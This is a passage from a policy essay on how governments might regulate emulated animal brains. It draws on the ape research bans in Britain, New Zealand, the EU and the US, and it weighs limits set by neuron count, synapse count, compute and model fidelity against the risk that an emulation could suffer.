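| Whole cortex (exists) | 9 million | 13% | No | No |
| Everything except the cerebellum | about 18 million | 26% | No | Yes |
| Cerebellum, neocortex and olfactory bulb only | about 68 million | 97% | Yes | No |
| Whole brain | about 70 million | 100% | Yes | Yes |

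The brainstem rule gives the more sensible answer in both middle cases. It also wouldn't apply to the current mapping projects, because neither the hippocampus nor the loop through the thalamus includes a brainstem. But a rule that covered any piece of brainstem would include the small model of eye movement in larval zebrafish, so it should refer to the parts that control arousal.

In software, a programmer can replace the brainstem with something simpler, which creates a difficulty that living brains do not. The Blue Brain Project's model of 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex had no connections from the rest of the brain, so the team injected random input to compensate. The model's spontaneous activity then resembled a living animal's, and the team could adjust the model to represent either a waking or an anaesthetised rat. If sentience needs only an active cortex, a model like this might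 be sentient without brainstem neurons. The rule would therefore have to cover any substitute that keeps a cortex in a waking state. On a strict reading, that would include Blue Brain's random input and perhaps the Fugaku model, which would make the line less clear.

Under the third option, *behaviour in a body*, a model would count as a mouse once it controlled a virtual body and acted like a mouse. This has the advantage of resembling how people judge animals. But the brain model can contribute little to lifelike behaviour, as Eon's virtual fly showed. Mineault found another example among the fly demonstrations of September 2026, a virtual fly that seemed to play the video game *Beat Saber*. Its maker said it was overtrained on a single song and made little use of what it saw.

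A behaviour test could also miss a model that feels something. A team could avoid the rule by never attaching a body, and a brain model without a body might suffer with no way to show it, much as Kate Bainbridge did when she was unresponsive.

A model's behaviour is more useful as something a licensed team must report than as a test of whether the team needs a licence. A regulator could require a team to apply before adding a brainstem or a substitute for one, and then to report how the model behaved. The choice of tests would still matter. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest standard virtual worlds in which mouse models would forage, meet other mice and escape from predators. If an emulated mouse can feel fear, the predator test would probably cause it.

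## Monkeys and great apes: what the research bans suggest

Monkeys are the last animals in the planned sequence before humans. No government has yet had to decide whether to allow an emulated monkey, but several have ended laboratory research on the great apes: chimpanzees, bonobos, gorillas and orangutans. Supporters of a ban on primate emulation could cite these decisions as proof that a government can stop research at a chosen species, but the precedent is weaker than it looks because scientists had little or no use for apes by then.

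### How governments ended research on apes

Britain acted first, announcing in November 1997 that it would no longer allow the use of great apes as laboratory animals. A Home Office minister later called this "a matter of morality" and said that the apes' cognitive and behavioural qualities made it unethical to treat them as expendable (Hansard, the official record of Parliament, 2002). The government named no exceptions, and another minister told the Lords that it could not foresee any justification for using apes (Hansard, 2002). But the ban was only a policy on granting licences, which a later government could reverse. *The Ban on the Use of Chimpanzees in Biomedical Research and Testing* argues for making it permanent and legally binding. The policy did almost no harm to British science. In 1985, a minister had already reported knowing of no great apes in experimental use (Hansard, 1985).

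New Zealand's *Animal Welfare Act 1999* requires anyone who wants to use a great ape in research, testing or teaching to get approval from the Director-General, a senior official. The Director-General may approve the work, even research on human disease, only if it is in the best interests of that ape, or if it benefits the ape's species and the likely harm does not outweigh the benefits.

New Zealand's law changed little in practice. Brosnahan (2000), in *New Zealand's Animal Welfare Act*, reports that the country had 34 great apes, none were in research and nobody proposed to use them. Campaigners had asked Parliament to give apes rights to life and to freedom from cruel treatment, arguing that apes are self-aware and capable of empathy. The committee examining the bill agreed to restrict experiments but refused the rights, because they would have turned a welfare bill into a rights bill.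 Brosnahan gives the example of Lola, a 36-year-old chimpanzee whose owners sold her to a circus proprietor in 1999. She died days after reaching Samoa, and the new law would not have saved her. Similarly, a rule that covered only research on emulations would not protect an emulated monkey in a computer game.

The European Union's 2010 directive bans experiments on great apes in every member state. The European Union justified this by their closeness to humans and their advanced social and behavioural skills. The directive's *Final Provisions* contain an emergency clause, which works as follows:

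1. A member state must have good grounds for believing that action is essential, either to preserve an ape species or to respond to an unexpected outbreak of a life-threatening or debilitating human disease.
2. No other species and no alternative method can achieve the purpose.
3. The state may then allow the work provisionally, but it must immediately send its reasons and evidence to the European Commission and the other member states.
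4. Within 30 days the Commission must put the case to a committee. It then either authorises the work for a fixed period or orders the state to withdraw permission.

The clause does not cover basic research. Bai (2008) reports in *EU Proposal Would Spare Great Apes From Medical Research* that when the Commission proposed the ban, nobody in the EU had tested anything on a great ape for six years, and Austria, Britain, the Netherlands and Sweden already had their own bans.

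The United States took longer, because its laboratories still held 937 chimpanzees in 2011. NIH had stopped breeding its own chimpanzees in 1995. In 2010 it planned to move a group from a site that did no invasive research to one where experiments could resume. After an outcry, it commissioned a review from the Institute of Medicine, an independent advisory body.

The Institute of Medicine's *Chimpanzees in Biomedical and Behavioral Research* (2011) was supposed to assess only scientific necessity, but the committee said it could not leave ethics out, because research on animals so genetically close to humans needs a stronger justification. It recommended that NIH allow biomedical research on chimpanzees only if no other model was suitable, the work could not ethically be done on people, and going without it would significantly slow or prevent important advances against serious disease. By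 that standard, most current biomedical use was unnecessary. The committee split evenly over whether developing a hepatitis C vaccine required chimpanzees, and it warned that a new disease might require them in future. Only 53 of NIH's more than 94,000 active projects used chimpanzees at the time.

NIH accepted the criteria and stopped funding new chimpanzee projects while it worked out the details (NIH, *Announcement of Agency Decision*, 2013). In 2013 it decided to retire about 300 chimpanzees and keep up to 50 in reserve, without breeding them (National Geographic, 2013). Two years later it gave up the reserve too. By then it had approved no new biomedical projects, and the government had listed captive chimpanzees as endangered, so any researcher whose work might harm one needed a permit. NIH (2015) knew of nobody who had applied. PBS's *Medical testing on chimpanzees no longer allowed*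 reports only one request to use a chimpanzee from the reserve, and the applicant withdrew it.

NIH's decision applied only to its own funding and animals, but the permit requirement also binds private companies. *America's Last NIH Research Chimps Are Retiring* (Prada, 2026) reports that the last 33 NIH chimpanzees are due to start moving to a sanctuary in early 2027.

### Monkeys stay in the laboratory

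The EU directive gives similar reasons for concern about monkeys, citing their genetic closeness to humans and their social skills. It says that experiments on primates worry the public more than any others, but concludes that biomedical research still needs monkeys. Laboratories may use them for basic research, for conservation or to study serious human diseases, but only if no other species would do. *Provisions on the Use of Certain Animals in Procedures* does not permit basic research on certain endangered monkeys.

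Britain follows the same approach. In 1995 the Home Secretary banned experiments on wild-caught primates unless an applicant could show an exceptional reason (Hansard (1995)), but laboratories could go on using captive-bred monkeys. NIH ended its 2015 announcement about chimpanzees by assuring readers that it would continue to support research on other primates. Apes and monkeys differ in their mental abilities, but scientists were also less interested in continuing to use apes, so the ape bans stopped little research that they still wanted to do.

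American officials have become less supportive of monkey research. In November 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) said it would end its own monkey studies. A month later the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said he wanted to stop all imports of primates for research, according to The Transmitter's *Two primate centers drop primate from their name*. A researcher points out in Scientific American's *CDC to End Monkey Research Program* that the CDC ran only a very small share of American primate studies.

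Most of the rest depends on seven federally funded primate centres. In December 2025, twenty congressional offices asked NIH to stop funding them within three to five years. FASEB, a federation of biological societies, opposes the request (Cobb, *FASEB Takes Action to Support National Primate Research Centers*, 2026). Congress has still given the centres $30 million for infrastructure, which annoyed campaigners at NAVS (*Crossroads2029 progress report*, 2026). The Oregon centre plans to shrink its colony and move towards non-animal methods. Its leaders dropped the idea of turning it into a sanctuary because no federal money was available, according to The Transmitter's *Oregon primate research center to downsize monkey colony*. China is building up its own primate facilities (The Transmitter, *U.S. national primate research centers face an uncertain future*, 2026).

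In November 2025, the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science. The government aims to cut the use of dogs and monkeys in certain drug studies by at least 35% by 2030. Neither this target nor the American decisions ban experiments on monkeys.

### How far away a monkey emulation is

Researchers have mapped monkey brains, but mostly at resolutions far too coarse for a connectome. For the marmoset, Majka and colleagues (2020) combined the results of 143 injections of tracers, which travel back along axons to the cell bodies. The resulting map shows which areas of the cortex send fibres to which others, but not which neurons connect to each other.

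*High-throughput mapping of a whole rhesus monkey brain at micrometer resolution* (Xu et al., 2021) describes imaging an entire macaque brain within 100 hours. Each point in the image covers 1 by 1 by 2.5 micrometres. That is fine enough to follow a labelled axon across the brain if few of its neighbours are labelled, but a connectome needs detail tens of times finer. Loomba and colleagues (2022) used electron microscopes to see individual synapses in macaque cortex, but only in small samples.

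The main obstacle to emulating a monkey brain is its size. A marmoset's brain has about 17 times the volume of a mouse's, and a macaque's about 190 times. Imaging a marmoset brain in five years would take roughly 700 to 850 of the fastest electron microscopes, against 40 to 50 for a mouse brain, and a macaque brain would take 8,000 or more. If a mouse map cost $100 million, as Schons hopes, then at the same price per cubic millimetre a marmoset map would cost about $1.7 billion and a macaque map about $19 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues warn that the images of even a small mammal's brain can fill exabytes (billions of gigabytes). Cheaper methods could change these figures, but a monkey emulation is much further off than a mouse emulation.

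### A ban that is easy only while nobody wants to break it

Extending an ape research ban to software would not stop any of the planned stages of brain emulation, because neither of the two main plans includes a chimpanzee and the ape rules do not cover humans. To stop the monkey stage, legislators would have to restrict research on emulated monkeys more strictly than any of these governments restricts research on living ones.

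They could probably do so now without much opposition, because nobody has a monkey emulation to give up. Brosnahan makes a similar point about New Zealand, which banned whaling and nuclear weapons when it had no whaling industry, nuclear power stations or nuclear arms to lose.

A ban on monkey emulation would become harder to maintain over time. Apes became easier to replace as other methods improved, so a ban on using them held back less research each year. Demand for a monkey emulation would probably rise as the technology improved, particularly if developers saw it as the last test before emulating a human. They could then argue that it met the Institute of Medicine's criteria because no mouse would be an adequate substitute, trying an untested method on a human mind would be unethical, and delay would hold up treatments for brain disease. The criteria that led to the end of laboratory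 research on chimpanzees might therefore permit a monkey emulation.

Opposition to animal experiments could also help the developers. The Institute of Medicine listed computer models among the alternatives that had made chimpanzees less necessary, and NIH has since announced more than $150 million for research methods that rely less on animals. An official who wanted to close a monkey colony might welcome an emulated monkey as a replacement and be reluctant to ban it.

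### If the mouse were already legal

Also, some of the reasons for the ape bans apply to software better than others. An emulation has no genome, so genetic closeness to humans cannot by itself justify protecting it. Britain's argument from cognition and behaviour applies better, since a faithful emulation would keep the animal's abilities. But none of the governments treated sentience as sufficient for a ban, or they would have had to give monkeys and mice the same protection. The Institute of Medicine counted research on other primates and genetically modified mice among the alternatives to using chimpanzees.

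A ban that started with emulated monkeys, after regulators had allowed emulated mice, would do little to prevent artificial suffering. Laboratories could already be running large numbers of beings that most people think can feel pain, and some of the work planned for emulated monkeys might shift to emulated mice.

The ban could still prevent some harms that are more likely in a monkey. Monkeys live in complex societies, so an emulation running alone might suffer from isolation in ways that a mouse would not. Living primates' social needs are already hard to meet in a laboratory, according to the EU directive. NIH agreed in 2013 that chimpanzees should have the chance to live in groups of seven or more. A similar rule for emulations would mean running at least seven brains to study one, which would multiply both the computing bill and the number of emulations that might suffer.

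A monkey ban might also slow progress towards a human emulation, if developers need to emulate a monkey first. This argument is about the risks of human emulation, so people could accept it without believing that an emulated monkey feels anything.

### An emergency clause for software

A legislature that banned primate emulations would probably want an emergency exception. The EU's clause is the obvious model, but it would need several changes.

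The first concerns timing. Chimpanzees already existed when the EU wrote its clause, so a laboratory could in principle have used them soon after an outbreak, whereas building a monkey emulation would take years. The exception would be useful only if someone had built the emulation before the emergency, which the ban is supposed to prevent. NIH's reserve of 50 chimpanzees suggests a compromise, in which a team could map a monkey brain and store the model without running it. A stored file presumably feels nothing, but nobody can check an emulation without running it, so the model might be useless when doctors needed it.

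The requirement that no alternative exists would also be hard to apply to monkey emulations. The law allows experiments on living monkeys, so they would often be an alternative. If they counted as one, regulators would almost never approve an emulation, and the experiments would go back to living animals. If they did not count, the exception could become routine. The drafters would have to compare harm to emulations directly with harm to living monkeys, which the clause for apes never required.

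The EU's 30-day deadline would be far too long for emulations. A state may let work on apes begin before the Commission's committee considers it, but a laboratory can do only a limited amount with a few animals in a month. An emulation running at 100 times normal speed would have more than eight years of experience in 30 days, and a laboratory could run many copies at once. Regulators would need to approve the work before the first run and limit the total running time across all copies as well as the number of days. They would also need to know where every copy was, or an order to stop might reach only some of them.

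New Zealand's exception would be much narrower. The Director-General's test would rule out nearly every first run, because starting an emulation could hardly be in the best interests of a being that did not yet exist. The test might still allow a laboratory to keep running an illegally started emulation if stopping it would be worse for the emulated monkey.

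## Limits set by neuron count, synapse count or computing power

A ban on emulated monkeys works only if people agree on which models count as emulated monkeys. A numerical limit would avoid that argument by requiring a licence for any model above a set number of neurons, synapses or arithmetic operations. Software can count these exactly, so an inspector could check the figure quickly. But the limit would be useful only if it separated models that might suffer from models that almost certainly don't, and size is a poor way to tell them apart.

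### Neurons

A legislator who wants a rule to cover vertebrates but not insects can't separate them with a limit on neuron count. A female fly's brain has 139,255 neurons, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), and a larval zebrafish's has about 100,000, so any limit high enough to permit emulating the fly would also permit emulating the zebrafish.

The fly's lead is also narrow, and it depends on what people count. Petkova and colleagues found 187,053 cell bodies in their larva and classed 116,000 of them as neurons, because the software had traced at least one synapse to each. They call this a lower bound, since the tracing often fails to connect a cell body to its branches, and some of the other 71,000 cells are probably neurons too. Janelia's larva has about 140,000 neurons, which puts it level with the fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone mapping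 the complete male fruit fly brain* reports over 166,000 neurons for a male's brain and nerve cord together, which puts the fly ahead again if the nerve cord is counted.

A limit between the fly and the mouse would be less sensitive to recounts. A limit of 50 million neurons, for example, would permit emulations of the fly and the larval fish and cover a complete mouse brain, even a four-week-old's. It would not cover a mouse emulation without a cerebellum, which would have only about 18 million neurons. A limit of 10 million would cover that emulation, but an adult zebrafish has almost exactly that many neurons.

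The hardest case for any mouse-level limit is a model of the human cerebellum that passed it years ago. *Simulation of a Human-Scale Cerebellar Network Model on the K Computer* (Yamaura, Igarashi and Yamazaki, 2020) describes the model, which has 68.6 billion point neurons, nearly 1,000 times as many as a mouse has and more than ten times as many as a macaque. The team modelled one square millimetre of cerebellum, with about 830,000 neurons, and repeated it 82,944 times, once for each node of a Japanese supercomputer. About 99% of the neurons are granule cells, the small cells that fill the cerebellum. The team connected the neurons at random, with probabilities based on known anatomy, because nobody has a wiring map of a human cerebellum.

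The model reproduced activity recorded in animals during a reflex that moves the eyes along with a moving scene. It could not learn, because the software could not change the connections. It ran 578 times slower than real time, so one simulated minute would have taken almost ten hours.

Few people would call this model a sentience candidate, since people can be conscious without a cerebellum and nobody has good evidence that a cerebellum feels anything by itself. The model includes brainstem cells from the pons and inferior olive, but they only feed signals into the cerebellum and do not regulate arousal, so they would not meet Birch's brainstem test. A mouse-level limit would still have required the team to get a licence to study an eye reflex.

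Some large networks don't copy any animal. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomly wired network used to test software. Spread over 1,024 graphics chips, it had about 230 million neurons, more than three times as many as a mouse. *China Builds World's Largest Neuromorphic Supercomputer* (Pereira, 2025) describes Darwin Monkey, a brain-inspired machine that simulates billions of neurons on roughly the power a household uses. A neuron limit would cover both, whatever their makers used them for.

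A limit set at the neuron count of a mouse brain would also miss a model of the macaque cortex run by Golosio and colleagues, which has only 4.1 million neurons. The model covers 32 vision-related areas, each represented by a patch of one square millimetre, and its activity resembled that of a lightly anaesthetised monkey at rest.

### Synapses

A limit on synapses would leave a wider gap between the fly and the mouse. The mouse total has to be estimated from a small sample:

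1. The cubic millimetre of mouse cortex that the MICrONS team mapped contains roughly 500 million synapses.
2. A mouse brain has a volume of about 440 cubic millimetres, and 500 million × 440 = 220 billion.
3. Nexithon Technologies puts the fly brain at roughly 50 million synapses, and 220 billion ÷ 50 million = 4,400.

The mouse brain has only 500 times as many neurons as the fly brain (70 million ÷ 140,000). The mouse synapse estimate is rough, because it assumes that the whole brain is as densely connected as the visual cortex. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the mapped cube as 0.2% of the brain, which implies a volume of 500 cubic millimetres and about 250 billion synapses. The fly's total is uncertain too. Google Research counts 125 million synapses in the male's brain and nerve cord, which would lower the synapse ratio to 1,760 (220 billion ÷ 125 million). That ratio is still much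 higher than the one for neurons.

Setting the limit by synapse count doesn't solve the problem of the fish. Petkova and colleagues detected 29.5 million connections from axons to dendrites (the branches that receive most signals) and 9.5 million from axon to axon, and they estimate that about 15% of these detections are false. Even with the false detections included, the total of 39 million is below the fly's.

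A synapse limit still covers the cerebellum model but treats it more sensibly than a neuron limit does. The model has nearly 1,000 times as many neurons as a mouse brain but about 25 times as many synapses (5.4 trillion), because it averages about 80 synapses per neuron, compared with roughly 3,000 in a mouse brain.

The table applies two possible limits, 50 million neurons and 100 billion synapses, to real brains and existing models.

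| System | Neurons | Synapses | Over 50 million neurons? | Over 100 billion synapses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larval zebrafish brain | 116,000–140,000 | 30–39 million | No | No |
| Fly brain | about 140,000 | about 50 million | No | No |
| Model of macaque visual areas | 4.1 million | 24 billion | No | No |
| Model of the whole mouse cortex | 9 million | 26 billion | No | No |
| Mouse brain | 70 million | about 220 billion | Yes | Yes |
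| Random network on 1,024 chips | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | Yes | Yes |
| Model of the human cerebellum | 68.6 billion | 5.4 trillion | Yes | Yes |

Both limits would cover a random network and a model of the cerebellum, but not two models of mammalian cortex, the structure that Brian Key and others consider essential for pain. Tadashi Yamazaki worked on the cerebellum model and also led the Japanese side of the mouse cortex project, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). Under either limit, he would have needed a licence only for the cerebellum model, which is less likely to feel anything than the cortex model.

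Size limits would also take effect long before anyone built a real emulation. A researcher who worked on the mouse cortex model told GeekWire that simulations on the scale of a monkey brain are "now within reach", but that biologically realistic ones would require far more experimental data.

### Computing power

The best-known limit of this kind is in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic steps of computer arithmetic).

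The limit counts training, which hardly applies to a brain copied from a wiring map. Shiu's team tuned a single number in its fly model. A legislator who borrowed the figure would therefore have to count the operations an emulation uses while it runs. With the estimate by Zanichelli and colleagues of 0.1 petaFLOP/s for a mouse made of simple neurons, the calculation is:

1. 0.1 petaFLOP/s is 10^14 operations a second.
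2. 10^25 ÷ 10^14 = 10^11 seconds.
3. A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so the emulation would reach the limit after roughly 3,200 years in real time.

A human brain has about 1,230 times as many neurons as a mouse brain (86 billion ÷ 70 million). If computing needs grow in proportion, a human emulation would use 1.23 × 10^17 operations a second and reach the limit in 8.1 × 10^7 seconds, or about 2.6 years. Zanichelli and colleagues elsewhere treat a million neurons as about 1% of a mouse brain, which implies a total of 100 million. With that total, the human emulation would take 3.7 years to reach the limit.

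These times depend heavily on how much detail each neuron has.

| Emulation running in real time | Operations per second | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Mouse, simple neurons | 10^14 | about 3,200 years |
| Mouse, Schons's estimate | 5–10 × 10^15 | about 30–60 years |
| Human, simple neurons | 1.2 × 10^17 | about 2.6 years |
| Mouse cortex only, highly detailed neurons | 2.3 × 10^17 | about 1.4 years |

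A detailed model of part of a mouse brain would therefore reach the limit before a simple model of a whole human brain. The first row matters more for welfare. A mouse rarely lives much beyond two years, so a laboratory could run an emulated mouse through more than a thousand lifetimes without reaching the limit. Like the cap in Bradley and Saad's story, the AI Act's figure would in practice not restrict brain emulation.

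Lowering the limit would not help much, because a limit low enough to protect one emulated mouse for one day would also cover a great deal of ordinary computing. Running the simple mouse emulation for a day takes about 9 × 10^18 operations. A computer that performs 10^15 operations a second does that many in under two and a half hours, whatever it is calculating.

Limits on neuron count and computing power can give very different results for the same model. The cerebellum model exceeded a mouse-level limit on neurons almost a thousandfold but never came near the AI Act's figure of 10^25 operations. The supercomputer it ran on had a peak speed of 11.3 petaFLOP/s and would have needed 28 years at that speed to perform that many operations.

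A legislator could instead limit operations per second, but a team could comply by running its emulation more slowly. If computation is enough for experience, an hour of pain in the slowed emulation would take longer on the laboratory's clock but would presumably still feel like an hour to the mouse. A limit on total operations avoids this problem, because a simulated hour takes roughly the same number of operations at any speed.

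### Whether a bigger brain matters more

A legislator might accept these anomalies if size were a good guide to moral importance. Some writers use neuron counts to estimate moral weight, which is how much one animal's welfare should count compared with another's. A human has about 390 times as many neurons as a chicken, so the simplest version of this method gives human welfare about 390 times the weight. In *What Neuron Counts Can and Can't Tell Us about Moral Weight*, Shriver grants that this is better than leaving animals out, and that neurons can at least be counted. In his summary for Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has tried to compare welfare across species, he considers three arguments for the method and rejects all of them as grounds for using neuron counts alone.

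The number of neurons in a brain only partly determines how much information it can process. Processing capacity also depends on how many connections the neurons have, how far apart they are, how quickly signals travel and how soon a neuron can fire again, and some of these factors favour small brains. This weakens the argument that animals with more neurons matter more because they are more intelligent. The argument's second step, from intelligence to moral weight, is weaker still. Few people think a child's pain matters less because the child would score lower on an intelligence test. Intelligence may even reduce suffering, since someone who understands that a pain will soon end can find it easier to bear.

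Brain scans offer mixed evidence for the suggestion that extra neurons produce more consciousness or stronger feelings. Some link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker cortex in one region, but others link greater pain to smaller volumes in areas associated with pain. Researchers have run hundreds of imaging experiments without finding a measure that reliably identifies pain in all conditions. The pattern of activity seems to matter more than the number of active neurons.

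Pain probably requires some representation of the body, some way of registering intensity and some connection to behaviour, and all of these need a minimum number of neurons, as Rethink Priorities accepts. If anyone knew that minimum, a regulator could safely ignore every model below it. But bees learn flexibly, play and recognise objects across different senses with small brains, so the minimum for such abilities would have to be well below a mouse's neuron count. Rethink Priorities would keep neuron counts as one factor among many and test directly for the abilities that matter.

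Moral weight is also a different question from whether a system can suffer at all. Weighting by neuron count would give the cerebellum model about 80% of a person's moral weight, which makes sense only if the model feels something. Anyone who accepts such weights should add them up across copies. Five hundred emulated flies would then matter as much as one emulated mouse, although each fly would be far below the limit.

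These objections support Birch's view that precautions should depend on markers of sentience, not brain size. One reason not to dismiss size completely is that large networks can do "qualitatively different things than small ones", according to Markus Diesmann, a neuroscientist who worked on the software for very large networks and is quoted by Futurism. But he was describing abilities, and a new ability need not come with feeling.

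### Splitting and compressing a model

A team could stay under a numerical limit by dividing its model into pieces. Large simulations already run this way. When Golosio and colleagues ran the macaque model on 32 chips, each chip held one area of cortex and sent its neurons' spikes to the others. Each chip held about 129,000 neurons on average, fewer than a fly has.

The same question arises with living cells. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (August 2026) described a computer that combines silicon with living human neurons, with an average of about 800,000 neurons per unit. Under a limit of one million neurons, each unit would be legal, but the whole rack would have about 16 times the limit.

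One remedy is to count together all the parts that exchange signals, but this would combine two emulated mice that see and hear each other in one virtual cage, which most people would call two animals. The drafters could instead add up only the neurons connected by simulated synapses. A team might then cut a brain in half and pass the same messages between the halves by another route, which would change the legal count but not what the brain did.

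Compression is harder to police. Golosio and colleagues note that one existing simulator handles up to 10 billion neurons without storing individual synapses, and that another generates connections only as it needs them. Under a law that counted stored synapses, such a model might have almost none. A team could also merge similar neurons into single units, as in simZFish, which represents most of a fish's brain with 36 units, or replace the cerebellum with a much smaller program that gives similar outputs. Merging neurons might remove or preserve whatever made the brain sentient, and no one could tell which from the new count.

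Birch advises discounting any marker of sentience that a developer may have gamed. A numerical limit is especially easy to game, because developers know exactly how far below it they are.

### What a number is good for

A numerical limit works better as a trigger for reporting than for a ban. The AI Act uses its limit partly this way. A developer whose model reaches it must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

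A rule for brain models might require a team to notify a regulator before running any model with more than 50,000 neurons whose wiring or physiology came from animal data. The threshold is low enough that new neuron counts for the fly or the fish would not change whether the rule covers them, and it leaves out the worm. The condition about animal data would exclude random test networks and ordinary AI systems. The notice could state the species, which brain regions the model includes, whether anything in it regulates arousal, and how many copies the team plans to run. The cerebellum model would have been a false alarm under this rule, but its team would only have had to fill in a form.

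Hobbyists complicate these limits because, as Nexithon Technologies notes, the male fly map lets anyone run a whole fly nervous system at home. The duty should therefore fall on whoever first publishes a model or substantially changes it, not on everyone who downloads a copy.

A regulator could also use numbers to set the terms of a licence. If the licence capped running time across all copies, the regulator could roughly check the laboratory's records against the number of operations performed.

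These limits are less useful for finding laboratories that don't report. A mouse emulation made of simple neurons would fit on four to seven modern AI chips, too few for anyone to notice. Scaled up by neuron count, a human emulation would need about 4,000 to 9,000 chips for memory alone. A regulator could ask data centres to report customers who run brain models on that many chips, but those customers would have passed the mouse stage long before.

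## Limits set by how faithful the model is, and how to check them

A limit on neuron count treats a randomly wired test network much like a careful copy of a mouse brain. A rule based on fidelity could distinguish between them because it would depend on how much of the animal's biology the model contains. But it would need an agreed scale and someone able to check where a model falls on it.

### Eleven levels and seven dimensions

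The 2008 roadmap ranks models by the smallest things they represent. Its levels, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala, run from coarse to fine:

1. modules that process information, as in classic AI
2. connections between brain regions
3. the average activity of groups of neurons
4. individual neurons that spike
5. ion channels, currents and voltages within each neuron
6. concentrations of neurotransmitters and metabolites
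7. proteins and gene activity
8. the states of protein complexes
9. the positions of those complexes inside the cell
10. the random behaviour of single molecules
11. quantum interactions

The 36-unit simZFish is at level 3, Shiu's fly model at level 4 and the Fugaku model of the mouse cortex at level 5. The consensus in an informal poll of workshop participants was that a human emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two participants thought coarser models might be enough, and two thought level 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least initially.

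Sandberg and Bostrom add that early emulations may need more detail than later ones, because researchers will not yet know what they can leave out. A rule that took effect at level 6 might therefore cover the first mouse emulation but not later, less detailed versions that worked just as well. A model can also mix levels. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who attended the workshop, told MIRI, a research institute, in 2014 that he expected emulations to work mostly at one level, with more detail in some places.

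The levels measure only depth, so a model of a tiny piece of cortex could rank above a model of a whole brain. Zanichelli and colleagues use seven dimensions, which separate depth from coverage. They call a model a *minimal brain emulation* if it:

- includes approximately all of the brain's neurons;
- takes its connections from an accurate map of the synapses;
- represents a diversity of cell types;
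- uses point neurons or something more detailed;
- runs on the timescale of spikes.

These requirements do not mention the other two dimensions, plasticity (how far connections change with experience) and neuromodulation (chemical signals that adjust whole circuits).

| Dimension | Steps, from lowest to highest | Fly model (2024) | Mouse cortex model (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connectivity | Artificial; simple rules; complex statistical rules; complete verified map | Measured map | Statistical rules |
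| Share of neurons | Small circuit; one or more brain areas; whole brain; whole body | 91% of the brain | 13% of the brain |
| Cell types | One; excitatory and inhibitory; subclasses; diverse types | Excitatory and inhibitory | Several types |
| Plasticity | None; short-term; more extensive; growth and pruning of connections | None | None |
| Neuron detail | Units without spikes; point neurons; compartments | Point neurons | Hundreds of compartments |
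| Neuromodulation | None; one system; several; several with feedback | None | None |
| Timing | None; slower than spikes; spikes; faster than spikes | Spikes | Spikes or faster |

The fly model meets four of the five requirements but falls short on cell types because it gives every neuron the same electrical properties. It narrowly meets the 90% threshold for coverage and would fail a 95% threshold. The mouse model has much more realistic neurons, but it lacks a measured map and leaves out most of the brain. Neither model is more faithful on every dimension, so a rule has to specify which dimensions count.

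Zanichelli and colleagues measure a model's accuracy, or how well its predictions match the animal, separately from whether it meets the minimum for an emulation. A team could therefore build a minimal mouse emulation that behaved nothing like a mouse. The list of ingredients is the better trigger for a welfare rule, because an inaccurate emulation might also suffer and because a team knows the ingredients before it runs the model.

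### A rule that combines species and fidelity

A legislator could set the species against the ingredients in a grid and choose a duty for each cell. One version might look like this:

| Species | Wiring from statistical rules | Measured map, without plasticity or without a body | Measured map, plasticity and a body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | None | None | Notify |
| Fruit fly, adult | None | Notify | Licence |
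| Zebrafish, larva | None | Notify | Licence |
| Mouse | Notify | Notify | Licence |
| Monkey | Notify | Licence | Ban |
| Human | Notify | Licence | Ban |

A supporter of Metzinger's moratorium would write "ban" in far more of the table's cells. Under the version above, Shiu's team would have notified a regulator in 2024, and so would Eon, because its virtual fly has a body but cannot learn. The team that built the mouse cortex model would also have submitted a form.

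The licence for mice could read as follows. Nobody may run a model of a mouse brain without a licence if:

- its connections come from a map of individual synapses, or a program generated them from such a map;
- those connections change with the model's activity;
- the model senses and acts through a real or simulated body.

The first condition specifies synapses because brain scans also produce maps, though much coarser ones. It includes generated connections because a team could otherwise train a program on the map to produce similar wiring, then claim that its model contained no measured connections.

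Like a behaviour test, this rule would let a team avoid the licence by leaving out the body. A safer rule would require a licence for any model with the map and either plasticity or a body. It would also cover a cube of visual cortex that could learn, so it should apply only to models that include the brain regions that regulate arousal, or a substitute for them.

### Nobody knows which details matter

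The rule includes plasticity and a body mainly because they make sentience easier to detect. Much of the evidence that insects and mice are sentient comes from learning, and an animal needs a body to show what it has learned. But there is no proof that sentience requires either, and people who can no longer form lasting memories still feel pain. Zanichelli and colleagues did not design their dimensions to answer this question, and they explicitly leave consciousness out of their analysis.

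A fidelity rule could forbid harmless work. If Seth is right that only living things are conscious, a digital mouse would feel nothing even at level 9, and researchers would have applied for licences unnecessarily.

It could also permit harmful work. According to global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness, information from the senses, memory and other systems competes for entry to a central workspace, which then broadcasts the winner back to all of them. A working group that included Birch found no obvious technical barrier to building a minimal workspace in software. A fairly simple program might therefore be sentient if the theory is right and the program could also represent things as good or bad for it. It would score close to the bottom on most of the seven dimensions, and the grid would have no row for it because it copied no species. Birch finds such sentience hard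 to believe and suggests this result may show how immature the theories are, but he does not think people can dismiss the possibility.

Birch's condition for emulations avoids the problem by using the animal's behaviour as a stand-in for the unknown details. This is prudent because nobody knows which details of a living mouse's brain matter either, and people protect mice largely because of how mice behave. To make a copy behave like a mouse, engineers would have to include everything that shapes a mouse's behaviour. If pain is part of what makes an injured mouse guard its foot, a copy without pain should behave differently from a real mouse in some way. If feelings had no effect on behaviour, behaviour would be poor evidence of sentience in living animals too.

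Engineers may use similar tests for their own reasons. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, propose using functional tests to decide which details an emulation needs. But an emulation has no behaviour to test before its first run, so a rule would still need a list of ingredients for deciding whether to allow that run.

### Four ways to check

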